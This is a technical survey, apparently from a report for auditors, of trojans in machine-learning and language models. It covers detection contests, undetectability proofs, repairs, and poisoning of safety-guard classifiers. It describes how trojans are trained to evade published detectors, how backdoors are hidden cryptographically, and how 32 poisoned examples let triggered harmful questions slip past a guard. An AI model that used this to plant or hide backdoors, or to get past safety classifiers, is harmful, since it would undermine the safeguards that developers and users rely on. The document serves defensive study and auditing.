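In the detection task, entrants had to distinguish clean classifiers from trojaned ones. In two other tasks, they knew that every classifier had a trojan. One task was to find the label the trojan produced, and the other was to find the position and shape of the patch. The organisers scored patch predictions by dividing the area shared by the predicted and true patches by the total area the two cover. Two patches of equal size that share half their area would score one third.

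| Task | Measure | Best existing method | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a trojan | ROC-AUC | 0.737 | 0.9998 |
| Find the label it produces | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Locate the trigger patch | Overlap | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Detect a trojan made by another entrant's method | ROC-AUC | 0.603 | 1.00 |

The last row comes from the competition's track for evasive trojans. Entrants received clean classifiers of handwritten digits and a list of 200 trojans to plant, each of which had to work more than 97% of the time. The organisers then ran three detectors on the resulting classifiers and used the highest ROC-AUC as the score, so a lower score was better for the entrant.

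Ordinary trojans scored 0.941 on this measure and the organisers' own evasive trojans scored 0.739. The top three entries scored between 0.493 and 0.542, near the chance level of 0.5. These scores overstate how well the entries evaded detection, because the scoring rewarded entrants for pushing two of the detectors below 0.5, and an auditor can reverse the answers of a detector that is reliably wrong. The third detector did fall to chance, even though the organisers had trained it on the trojans it was meant to detect.

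For the final round, the organisers trained 1,000 digit classifiers, half of them with trojans made by the second-placed team's method. Established detectors did badly again, and two of them did no better than chance. But two teams reached a ROC-AUC of 1.00 with new detectors. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a trojan which evades every existing detector may still be easy for a new one to detect.

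The near-perfect detection scores are encouraging for defenders, but the competitors had unusual help. In the main detection task, they received 1,000 labelled classifiers made the same way as the test models, and the winning detector learned from simple statistics of their weights. An auditor who faces a new attack has no such examples. Most winners also used different methods for different datasets and architectures, so their scores don't come from a single detector that worked everywhere.

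### Detecting a trojan, recovering its trigger and finding an input that works

In the 2022 results, the best entrants could tell almost perfectly whether a classifier had a trojan, but the best attempt to locate the trigger overlapped with it by only 28.4%. Claims that trojan detection is "solved" therefore need scrutiny, because a detector can recognize trojaned models by their slightly unusual weights without identifying anything about the trigger.

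A detection score is enough for an auditor who only has to accept or reject a model, but it doesn't provide an input for testing the safeguards built from that model.

Finding an input that produces the payload is also different from recovering the exact trigger. In an experiment with patches on traffic signs, TrojAI's evaluators examined patches that worked more than 80% of the time on a type of sign for which the model had a planted trigger. Of these patches, 73% produced the same wrong label as the planted trigger. Most of these looked like the original, but one patch placed on the sign had the same effect as a colour filter applied to the background.

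Such a patch would be enough to test a guard, since it triggers the same misbehaviour. In the other 27% of cases, the patch caused a different mistake, so the evaluators had found a weakness but not the planted trojan. In Hughes and colleagues' tests on language models, gradient-based searches also found inputs that worked, but not the planted triggers.

A low score for recovering exact triggers can understate a method's usefulness. A high success rate at finding inputs that work can overstate it, because people can often find such inputs for clean models too.

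A person may also need to recognise what a search has found. A 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, tested this on one image classifier with 16 trojans. The organisers showed entrants' reconstructed triggers to 100 people, who had to identify each trigger from eight options. A method from TrojAI's evaluators, which used an image generator to make reconstructions look more natural, had the second-highest average recognition rate. People recognised its reconstruction of the clownfish trigger 92% of the time, the sandwich 88%, the elephant-skin texture 5% and the apple 3%, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing. Text triggers are easier to read than textures, but an auditor may still not notice that a list of odd tokens points to a subject such as classical music.

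### What these contests did not test

The tested models differ from a large base checkpoint in important ways. Reese and colleagues list audio models, models with more than about 7 billion parameters, advanced reasoning models and AI agents among the areas TrojAI left for later work. They also had little opportunity to study trojans introduced at particular stages of assistant training, such as reinforcement learning from human ratings.

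The evaluators added trojans to all of TrojAI's large language models by fine-tuning, even those in the April 2024 round, which was called "llm-pretrain". The 2022 challenge used only image classifiers. Its organisers left out language models because researchers had not yet explored hard-to-detect trojans in them.

Jane Street's puzzle used far larger models, but all of them had trojans, so it couldn't measure how often participants would mistake a clean model for one with a trojan.

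TrojAI's closest equivalent to a base checkpoint was an image classifier trained from scratch. Teams testing these classifiers could learn from hundreds of labelled models of the same kind. TrojAI also scored each model separately, so its results can't be used to estimate how often a verdict on a base model would hold for a safeguard fine-tuned from it.

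## Attackers who know the detector, and the limits proved for any detector

Most of the detection rates so far were measured on trojans whose makers did nothing to avoid the detector. An attacker can download a published detector and run it on the trojaned model before releasing it. Suppose a detector catches 36 of 41 trojaned models, as the scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues did, and misses the rest mostly by chance. An attacker who keeps retraining the same trojan until the detector passes it will need about eight attempts on average. The detection rate for the model they release is zero, so a clean audit does not change the probability of a trojan.

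An attacker who understands the detector can train the model to avoid what the detector measures. Such training reduced trigger recovery to zero in Khilar's weight scan without weakening the trojan, and entrants in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge made established detectors perform at about chance. An auditor could keep the detector private to prevent this, but then outsiders couldn't check its error rates.

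### Evading one comparison at a time

Petrowitsch and colleagues also tested whether any of their methods for comparing a model with its clean parent holds up against different kinds of evasion. One method compares weights, and the others compare activations (ADL) or output probabilities (Diff Mining) on ordinary text. The tests covered 12 settings: the five trojaned models, the LoRA version of the harmful-compliance model, and an evasive version of each of these six, trained to hide signs of the payload when the trigger is absent.

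The best method decoded the weight difference with the J++-lens. In 11 of the 12 settings, it ranked a word characteristic of the payload in its top ten. The exception was the ordinary version of the Elon Musk trojan, where the highest such word ranked 20th. The plain J-lens did worse because it raised the same unrelated words in many layers, which crowded out the payload's words when the researchers combined the layers.

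The matched controls support the results for every trojan except harmful compliance. In the four controls for the other trojans, the method ranked no payload word higher than 730th. For harmful compliance, a refusal word ranked second in the LoRA control, first in the ordinary trojaned model and third in the evasive one. Petrowitsch and colleagues discount one of the 11 successes for this reason, but the same control casts doubt on both LoRA results. With full fine-tuning, the ranks were 7 and 4 in the trojaned models and 44 in the control, a fairly small gap.

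The evasive training barely affected the weight method but defeated the comparison of outputs. For the three trojans where Diff Mining had ranked a payload word first or second, the highest-ranked payload words in the evasive versions came 789th, 8,582nd and 274th. The trojans still worked. For example, the evasive classical music trojan made the model mention whales on 80% of prompts about classical music, compared with 79% for the ordinary version.

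The researchers also tried two ways of evading the weight method, both on the trojan that makes the model mention whales after a fixed string. One rearranged the model's internals without changing its behaviour, and the other confined the trojan to matrices the method doesn't examine. The table shows the best rank of any whale word.

| Method | No evasion | Trained to hide on ordinary text | Internals rearranged | Trojan in unexamined matrices |
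|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| ADL, J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

No method withstood both kinds of evasion. The two models that evaded the weight method still mentioned whales on 95% to 98% of triggered prompts and at most 1% of others. Rearranging produces a large weight difference that might alert an auditor, but leaving some matrices unchanged is less suspicious because ordinary LoRA adapters often do the same.

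These figures may overstate how well the evasive training hides a trojan. For every trojan except harmful compliance, the training suppressed the same words that the researchers then searched for, so other words related to the payload might still have revealed the trojan. On the other hand, if the triggered examples had been a tiny part of a large, legitimate fine-tune, the strongest patterns in the weight difference would mostly have reflected the legitimate part, and the weight method might have missed the trojan even without evasive training.

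### Running several methods together

Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both weight comparisons and comparisons on ordinary text. In the whale experiments, using both would always have put a whale word at the top of at least one list. But the researchers tested each evasion separately, so it isn't known whether a trojan could evade both at once.

Running more methods also produces more false alarms. The study has no combined false positive rate because its methods return lists of words, which someone still has to interpret. For detectors that give verdicts, suppose each of k detectors flags a share f of clean models, their mistakes are independent, and the auditor rejects any model that at least one of them flags. The combined false positive rate is

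1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

Four detectors with false positive rates of 2% would together flag 7.8% of clean models.

The auditor can limit the total false-positive rate by making each detector's threshold stricter, but each detector then catches fewer trojaned models. In the earlier example, a detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.92 caught about 37% of trojaned models when set to flag 1% of clean ones. Two such detectors, each set to flag 0.5% of clean models, together flag about 1% of clean models and catch about 48% of trojaned ones. If the attacker has learned to evade one of them, the pair still catches about 28%, while an auditor who relied only on the evaded detector would catch almost none.

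Real detectors probably share some of their mistakes. In TrojAI, at least half of the best detectors often wrongly flagged the same clean models. With shared mistakes, there would be fewer extra false alarms and fewer extra detections than in this example. The auditor could instead reject a model only when both detectors flag it. This would greatly reduce false alarms, but the attacker would then need to evade only one detector.

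### Trojans that no efficient detector can find

Some trojans would escape every detector fast enough to be practical. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier is accurate, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. The key holder can work out a suitable change for each application, so the trigger is not one fixed phrase.

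A trojan is undetectable in their sense if no efficient algorithm can tell the trojaned model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. If d is a detector's detection rate and f its false positive rate, then for every efficient detector

d − f ≈ 0.

A clean audit would then provide no evidence about whether the model has a trojan. How widely this applies depends on whether the auditor can only query the model or also has its weights.

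Goldwasser and colleagues use digital signatures to plant a trojan in any classifier, and auditors with only query access cannot detect it. In a signature scheme, a secret key produces signatures and a public key checks them. The trojaned model treats one part of its input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Forging a signature is infeasible, so no one without the secret key can find even one input on which the trojaned model differs from the original. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

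Having the weights wouldn't help the auditor find such an input, so trigger inversion would fail. But the auditor might be able to tell from the weights that the network contains a signature checker, because this construction isn't designed to hide it. The auditor could then reject the model without seeing the payload.

The guarantee against auditors who have the weights covers far fewer models, only networks with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is random and never trained. The attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, hiding in them a faint repeating pattern along a secret direction. Detecting this pattern is a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that much of post-quantum cryptography relies on. If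 those lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can detect the trojan, even with the weights and the training data.

A second version, for networks with a different activation function, relies on the hardness of sparse PCA, the task of telling pure noise from noise that varies slightly more along a hidden direction involving only a few coordinates. These hardness assumptions are unproved, and an efficient solution to one of the problems would remove the guarantee that depends on it.

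Further training may not remove these trojans either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a network with one extra layer so that it computes the same function but doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method. A developer would notice that such a base model learned nothing from fine-tuning. But most natural versions of the signature checker also resist gradient descent, and an attacker might be able to add one while leaving the rest of the model trainable. It is an open question whether the trojans that are undetectable from the weights can survive further training.

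### Extensions to deeper networks

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the guarantee to pretrained image classifiers like those people download from public repositories. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, their trojans had attack success rates of 93.5% to 99.6%. They ran three existing detectors, including Neural Cleanse, on models trained on CIFAR-10 and two other datasets. The gap between detection rate and false positive rate averaged only 12 percentage points.

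The proof needs a definition of a clean model, but pretrained weights don't follow a known random distribution. Choudhary and colleagues therefore define a clean model as the original with random noise added to its weights, too little to change how it classifies any image. Telling the trojaned model from this noisy version is at least as hard as sparse PCA. But the proof doesn't cover an auditor who has the original file and can see that the weights have changed. The trojans also lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, which someone who knew the original's accuracy might notice. The proof shows only that a detector's advantage shrinks towards zero as layers get wider, so it gives no firm limit for a network of a particular size.

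The results so far limit only detectors that run in a reasonable time. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that for some deep networks, even unlimited computing power wouldn't help a detector. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences between their inputs too much. The attacker plants a secret list of numbers, z. Adding z to any input changes the input considerably but barely changes the model's output.

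Between the trojaned and honest models, the total variation distance, which is the largest value of d − f that any test can achieve, is roughly

√(m/n),

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the first layer compressed a million numbers into 100, this would be 0.01, so even a perfect test would flag trojaned models only about one percentage point more often than clean ones.

An auditor with unlimited computing power could find a list like z by trying every possibility. But honestly trained models of this type also have such lists, although no one knows what they are, so finding one wouldn't show that anyone had tampered with the model. The weakness would still be real, as with a natural trojan.

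Neither extension covers ordinary language models, which usually train their first layer instead of leaving it random. Kalavasis and colleagues did extend undetectability to language models, using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical, and point out that in this result even the honest models have to contain scrambled programs.

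### Judging one input at a time

Since a trojan can be undetectable in the model as a whole, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender a different task, which is to decide whether a particular input activates the trojan. They define it as a game:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function g from an agreed class, such as all networks of a certain size.
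2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a trojaned function g* from the same class. It must give a different answer from g on x*, but may differ from g on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either g and a random input, or g* and the trigger x*, and has to say which.

A class of functions is defendable if the defender can almost always win when ε is small enough. The trigger must be random, because attackers who could choose it could set up the game so that the original and trojaned functions were interchangeable, and the defender would have no way to tell which one had been altered.

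With unlimited computing power, the defender can win by learning from the model's own answers. They take many small random samples of inputs and answers, learn a new function from each, and let these functions vote on the input in question. If the trojan is rare, most samples contain no triggered inputs, so the learned functions tend to give the original answer. The defender rejects the input if the vote disagrees with the model. The best achievable probability of winning is

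max(½, 1 − Θ(Vε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. V is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination.

The defender therefore wins reliably only if the trojan affects far less than 1/V of inputs. V grows with the number of parameters, so for a model with billions of parameters, the guarantee covers only trojans that almost never activate.

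Whether an efficient defence exists depends on the class of functions. Christiano and colleagues prove that any class that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. Defence can be easier than learning. For example, if every input to a decision tree is equally likely, a rare exception requires an unusually long series of tests, so the defender can check how many tests the tree applied to the input. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, the class of all circuits of reasonable size can't be defended efficiently, because the attacker can scramble the circuit to hide the exception.

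For an auditor, these results support monitoring a model in use more than approving a checkpoint before release. Real attackers also choose their own triggers, so the positive results don't carry over directly. But Christiano and colleagues point out that access to the training process might reveal a trigger hidden in the finished model. In their circuit example, a defender who knew the secret key used to build the circuit could easily detect the trigger.

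### Why poisoned training must leave a learnable trigger

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker who can only poison training data can't get this kind of cryptographic protection. Such an attacker has a secret rule for which inputs count as triggers, and the rule reaches the model only through labelled examples. If the attack works, training has produced a model that recognises new triggers, so training has learned the rule. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn it too:

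h(x) = B(Train(S), x).

Here S is the set of labelled examples, and B is 1 if the trained model produces the payload on input x and 0 otherwise. The function h is the defender's copy of the rule. If a rule is too hard to learn from examples, as a signature check would be, the model can't learn it from the developer's training either, so the trojan won't respond to new triggers.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Whether a list was a trigger depended on the number in one secret position under an easy rule, and on a secret combination of all 16 numbers under a hard rule. With 10,000 triggered examples of the easy rule, the trojaned models classified 86% to 94% of new lists correctly, and the defender's models 85% to 93%. With the hard rule, both stayed between 48% and 51%, close to the 50% expected from guessing,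 even though the trojaned models had memorised most of their training examples.

Defenders also did about as well as attackers on three published attacks with subtler triggers, based on sentence structure, writing style or combinations of words. The attacks averaged 79% to 90% accuracy, and the defenders averaged 80% to 88%.

An auditor's difficulty is getting labelled examples at all. If the trigger is a fixed phrase, one or two triggered prompts would probably reveal it, and the auditor would hardly need the theorem. Kaneko states that the result concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting a trojan or finding a first trigger.

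In one experiment, Kaneko started without labelled examples, used PICCOLO to suggest likely triggers, and labelled them by checking whether the trojaned model produced the payload. When the trigger was one or two strings that both had to be present, these labels worked as well as the true ones. With three to eight strings, the defender typically needed about three times as many examples. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. Kaneko also gave PICCOLO the payload to search for, which an auditor may not know.

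### Which results apply to which base

Kaneko's argument concerns an attacker who can only label examples, so it doesn't contradict the proofs of undetectability, which assume attackers who can do more. Goldwasser and colleagues assume an attacker who can modify the network or choose the random numbers used in training. In the game from Christiano and colleagues, the attacker chooses the trojaned function directly. Kaneko also cites Draguns and colleagues, who wrote cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights so that an auditor can't elicit the payload even with access to the weights.

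The practical evasions in this section also need more than poisoned data. Khilar's attacks and those tested by Petrowitsch and colleagues require control over training or the finished model file. Someone who can only publish web pages lacks that control but can still choose a trigger that existing detectors handle badly, such as a topic.

An auditor of a downloaded base model has to consider an attacker who constructed the weights, unless the auditor trusts the supplier and has checked that the file is the supplier's own. If their cryptographic assumptions hold, the proofs of undetectability rule out a detector that works on every possible model. They don't show that such an attacker could hide a trojan from every test in a language model of practical size, and no one has demonstrated this. Evasion of a particular published detector is a much more immediate risk, because researchers have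 already achieved it with few resources.

A trojan in a base model trained in-house is more likely to come from poisoned web text, and Kaneko's argument applies if the attacker has no other influence on training. The developer can also search the training data and earlier checkpoints for the examples that the argument requires. An employee who can alter the weights or the training run doesn't meet that condition, and reviewing the code and data isn't enough to rule out tampering with the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having several servers generate those numbers jointly, which makes them truly random as long as at least one server is honest.

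## What to do when a checkpoint is flagged

An alarm from a scan or a trigger search is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the checkpoint contains a trojan. The auditor still has to find out whether the candidate trigger changes the model's behaviour and whether it does the same to clean models. The developer then has to decide whether to discard the checkpoint, repair it or restrict its use.

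### Confirming the alarm

A trigger search may try thousands of candidates on a few prompts each, so some will score well by luck. Suppose a model produces the payload on 5% of prompts for unrelated reasons. If an auditor tries 24,000 harmless tokens on 20 prompts each, about 60 of them will seem to work on at least a quarter of the prompts. The auditor should therefore retest each promising candidate on a few hundred prompts that the search didn't use, and run the same prompts without the candidate. The payload rate will fall to about 5% for tokens that scored well by luck but stay high for a real trigger.

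A weight scan doesn't run the suspect model, so a candidate trigger it finds needs this test even more. The candidate may be only one word of the full trigger. The scan can also flag a trigger whose trojan no longer works. In one Qwen model, Khilar's attempt to disguise a trojan destroyed it, but the scan still ranked the trigger first.

The auditor should then try the candidate string on clean models. Reese and colleagues point out that jailbreaks tend to work on many models, whereas a planted trigger is specific to one. A string that also makes unrelated clean models misbehave is therefore more likely to exploit a natural trojan.

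If the flagged checkpoint is a base model, its own fine-tunes are a poor comparison because they may have inherited the trojan. The developer may also have trained its other models on the same poisoned web pages, so at least one comparison model should come from another developer.

A trigger that works only on the flagged checkpoint can still be harmless, because the developer may have planted it to fingerprint the model. The auditor can ask the developer and also look at the payload, since a licence notice is much less worrying than a false verdict of "safe".

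Some detectors give a score but no candidate trigger. For these cases, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, propose a test based on their finding that a trojaned model learns a new trojan more easily. They train the suspect and a clean model on the same made-up triggers and flag the suspect if

L(clean) − L(suspect) > τ,

where L is the loss at the start of training and τ is a threshold. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the gap was similar whether the suspect had one trojan or nine. But the existing trojans and the new one came from the same set of examples, so the suspect may simply have been familiar with that kind of trigger. They report no false positive rate.

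### How to measure a repair

A repair has to remove the trojan without ruining the model. IARPA's programme combined both aims in a score called fidelity:

fidelity = [(A_before − A_after) / A_before] × (M_after / M_before).

A is the attack success rate and M is the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test. If a repair lowers the attack success rate from 100% to 20% and the MMLU score from 60% to 54%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a clean model, the first factor counts as 1, so fidelity depends only on how much of its MMLU score the model keeps.

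A developer who plans to build guards needs more than this one number. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) also measures how often a repaired model answers harmful requests and how far its output probabilities have shifted on ordinary prompts. Even if the payload never appears in responses to 200 triggered prompts, the true rate could still be about 1.5%, and an attacker can keep trying.

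### Repairs that use the trigger

Fine-tuning the model on clean data may not remove a trojan, since the sleeper agents kept theirs through further training. Kim and colleagues planted six trojans in each of two 4-billion-parameter models. The payloads were an insult, a refusal and a secret key inserted into code. After clean fine-tuning, average attack success rates were still 69% and 65%. Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change the model's response to it.

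If the auditor knows the trigger, the developer can insert it into ordinary prompts and train the model to answer them normally. After this training, the trojans still worked about 29% of the time on average in both models. The insults and refusals almost disappeared, but the trojans that affected code still worked 84% to 92% of the time. This may be because the repair data consisted of general instructions.

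Kim and colleagues' own method, NEEDLE, edits the weights directly. It finds a direction b for the trojan as a simple linear probe does, by taking the difference between average activations on triggered and ordinary responses. The simplest edit would stop the model's layers from writing anything along b. But b overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests, and on one Gemma model this edit raised the share of harmful responses by 14 percentage points.

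NEEDLE therefore finds four refusal directions and puts them in the columns of a matrix R. It removes their contribution from b and uses what remains, u, to edit each output matrix W:

u = b − RRᵀb

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖².

The edited matrix has no output along b, and its output along the refusal directions is unchanged. A further step corrects for the effects of edits in earlier layers. On the same Gemma model, the full method limited the rise in harmful responses to about 6 points. Across all six trojans, attacks still succeeded an average of 1.7% of the time on Gemma and 5% on Qwen, and the average loss of ability was below 1%.

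NEEDLE did worst on trojans whose payload was a refusal, where up to 15.5% of attacks still succeeded. In those models, the trojan's direction was hard to separate from the behaviour the method tries to preserve. Kim and colleagues didn't test guards, but a trojan that makes a guard return a false "safe" verdict could cause a similar problem, because it may overlap with the guard's normal way of representing harm.

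### Khilar's removal tests

Khilar compared several repairs on 17 small models, which had five different triggers and an attack success rate of 1.00. Fine-tuning for one pass through clean data left the rate at 0.99.

Khilar then took the top token from the weight scan and edited layers 0 to 5 so that they no longer responded to that token's direction. The average attack success rate fell to 0.14. In 14 models, the trojan almost disappeared with little change in accuracy or fluency, but the results for each trigger imply that two of the other models kept the trojan at full strength and one kept about a third of it.

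The two complete failures probably happened because the scan chose the wrong token. In one model it chose "phase", which came from a decoy, and in the other it chose "capital", an ordinary word in questions about capital cities. Average accuracy for the second model's group fell from 0.88 to 0.71, which suggests the second model could barely answer the questions any more. Confirming the candidate before editing would have avoided both mistakes.

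Broader edits reduced accuracy more. Removing the top three tokens left an attack success rate of 0.30 and lowered accuracy to 0.61. Khilar also tried to remove the payload by subtracting a general tendency to agree with users, which lowered the attack success rate to 0.03 but cut accuracy from 0.87 to 0.67. Even editing a random token reduced the attack success rate to 0.65, so any disturbance to the model may account for part of the benefit.

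Restoring the suspicious weights isn't a reliable repair either. When Khilar reset all the weights the scan had examined to their values in the clean base model, the attack success rate was still 0.97. The scan finds a trace of the trigger, but the trojan's behavior may depend on other weights.

On six other triggers, Khilar compared the edit with deleting the recovered token from the prompt. The attack success rate averaged 0.10 after the edit and 0.05 after deletion. Deletion did equally well on four triggers, better on one (0.23 against 0.59) and slightly worse on one (0.07 against 0.00). Deletion did not change accuracy on ordinary prompts.

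However, the deletion filter has to run in front of every copy of the model, whereas an edit to the weights is copied with them. Words like "ledger" and "protocol" also occur in normal messages, and deleting them could change the meaning of what a guard is judging. The developer could instead send any message containing such a word to an unrelated guard or a person.

### Repairs that don't need the trigger

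When the trigger is unknown, developers can try pruning, which removes neurons that seem to support the trojan, or distillation, which trains one model to imitate another on clean inputs. Fine-Mixing requires a clean model. It blends that model's weights with the flagged checkpoint's weights, then fine-tunes the result.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, plant trojans of their own to help remove the unknown one. Their method, Locphylax, needs the model's weights and some clean training data. It works in two stages:

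1. Train the suspect to give a harmless fixed answer, such as "What can I say", after either of two made-up triggers. An added penalty pulls the final-layer activations for the two triggers together.
2. Train the model to answer normally when those triggers are present.

In the first stage, Lin and colleagues found that the unknown trigger's activations moved towards those of the planted triggers, and that the planted answer tended to replace the original payload. Correcting the planted trojans can then correct the unknown one. Locphylax reduced the average attack success rate to 4.41% on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point on average. It also worked on trojans added by editing weights directly or by reinforcement learning, with attack success rates of at most 8.25%.

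BackFlush, from Rachapudi and colleagues, trains the suspect on unrelated clean material, in this case science questions, and then makes it unlearn them. The unlearning step minimises

1 − cos(h, −h₀),

where h is the model's average final-layer activation on the science questions and h₀ is its value before unlearning. The loss reaches zero when h points in the opposite direction from h₀. Training on other clean questions continues throughout to preserve the model's ability. The table compares attack success rates, in per cent, on a Mistral, a Llama and a Qwen model.

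| Repair | Locphylax experiments | BackFlush experiments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6, 95.0, 99.3 | 93.6, 93.3, 98.5 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 41.5, 90.3, 89.6 | Not tested |
| Distillation | 60.1, 55.3, 89.3 | Not tested |
| Fine-Mixing | 18.7, 27.5, 9.4 | 27.8, 27.1, 35.1 |
| Locphylax | 5.9, 2.9, 4.4 | 13.3, 27.1, 22.9 |
| BackFlush | Not tested | 1.0, 0.8, 0.7 |

Locphylax did much worse when its competitors tested it on different triggers and payloads. Rachapudi and colleagues argue that unlearning planted triggers doesn't reliably remove the original trojan. Their own method made the models slightly worse at predicting simple stories, and it has had no comparable outside test. Their paper also gives the size of the Llama and Qwen models as about 1 billion parameters in one place and 7 to 8 billion in another.

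BackFlush's detection step requires a clean model, although Rachapudi and colleagues call the method "knowledge-free". They tested it only on trojans added by fine-tuning, and Lin and colleagues didn't test their method on any from pretraining, so neither method has been shown to repair a base model poisoned through web text.

A bigger difficulty is that a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate after the repair. Removing the planted trojan is weak evidence that the original is gone. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) took a similar method designed for image models and adapted it to a search system. The method completely removed the planted trojan, but the original still worked.

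### Results from IARPA's programme

IARPA's programme also tested repairs on models that the teams hadn't seen. Simple weight pruning left an attack success rate of 24% on image classifiers and reduced the accuracy of clean classifiers to 51%. A better method, which corrected a classifier's activations by comparing them with those from 300 reference images, left an attack success rate of 7% and kept accuracy at 96% or above. But that method was trained on 288 classifiers, half of them trojaned, and assembling a similar set of large base models would be impractical.

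Results on language models were much worse. The best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and attacks still succeeded 66% of the time after repair. The published averages imply that three sevenths of the test models were clean, so a program that changed nothing would have had a fidelity of about 0.43. Another entry reduced the attack success rate to 41%, but its models scored only 25% on MMLU, the same as guessing among four options.

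Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved. A repair can reduce the danger, but the defender can't be certain that no weakness remains.

### Discarding, repairing or restricting the checkpoint

A confirmed trojan is a strong reason to discard a checkpoint that will serve as the base for several guards, because whoever planted it could have planted another. If one attacker in five plants a second trojan, and a search would find it half the time, there is still about an 11% chance that one remains after a search finds nothing. That is far above the 1% prior used earlier for an unexamined model.

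A repair aimed at the known trigger may leave a second trigger untouched, and *Lethe* (2025) warns that fine-tuning repairs have limited success against trojans with several triggers. If the developer builds three guards from the repaired base, the remaining trigger might disable all three. Repairing a single guard would put much less at risk if an unrelated model backed it up.

Later training can also undo a repair. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), models repaired by pruning regained high attack success rates after training on as few as 50 poisoned examples. The experiment used vision-language models, but developers of text guards also train repaired models further, often on data from many sources.

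A developer who downloaded the model may lose little by discarding it if a suitable replacement exists. A developer who pretrained it would lose much more, but can use the confirmed trigger to search the training data, remove the poisoned documents and restart from a checkpoint saved before the model trained on them. The auditor should then test the trigger on the replacement or retrained model, since either may have been trained on the same web pages.

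The case for discarding the checkpoint is weaker if the alarm came from a natural trojan, since a replacement will probably have weaknesses of its own. Repair and input filtering make more sense in that case, as long as the developer measures the result on the finished guard.

If a trojaned model can't be replaced immediately, the developer can restrict it to work where outsiders don't control the input, and filter out the known trigger. Reese and colleagues suggest combining a lightweight filter that rejects suspicious inputs with a slower repair of the model. Until a replacement is ready, the guards should be built from a different base model, and the developer should test the confirmed trigger on every guard already in use.

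## What a clean base audit says about the guards built from it

A clean audit of a base checkpoint is direct evidence only about that checkpoint. To conclude that the guards fine-tuned from it have no trojans either, a developer needs four premises:

1. If the base had a trojan that could affect a guard, the audit would have found it.
2. The file the auditor examined is the file the developer fine-tuned.
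3. Fine-tuning did not add a trojan.
4. Anything harmless in the base is still harmless in a model that classifies messages.

Measured detection rates support the premise about the audit only for a narrow group of trojans. With a 1% prior, a clean result from Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner lowers the chance of a trojan to about 0.12% for trojans like the fine-tuned ones in their test, but leaves it at about 1% for a kind the scanner can't detect. In theory, some attackers could also build trojans that no efficient audit would find.

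### Whether the audited file is the one in use

A developer who fine-tunes its own guards can easily check whether the training run loads the same file that was audited. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, for each file. If the hashes match, the files are the same.

A customer who downloads a finished guard can't do this. Someone who has audited the public Llama-3.1-8B has to trust Meta's statement that Llama Guard 3 started from the same weights. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's is a partial check. Fine-tuning changes weights only slightly, so a large difference would suggest a different starting model, but a guard built from a copy of the base with a few altered neurons would still pass.

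Hugging Face offers signatures for models, but *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that few people use them and that no standard integrity check works across platforms.

Customers may also want to know that the audited guard is the one checking their messages. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a way to use secure hardware to prove that a particular guard ran. The proof doesn't show that the guard's verdicts were right. It also requires the guard to be open source, which lets a dishonest operator look for jailbreaks.

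### Trojans from the guard's own training data

A clean base can still produce a trojaned guard. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with LoRA to flag harmful biology questions. They added to the training set up to 32 harmful questions that began with a secret phrase and were labelled "harmless". With 32 of these, almost every harmful question that began with the phrase got past the guard, whether the training set had about 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples.

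They then fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 on an internal Anthropic dataset. With 32 poisoned examples, 67 of 100 triggered questions got past the guard, and with 128, all 100 did. They did only one training run for each amount.

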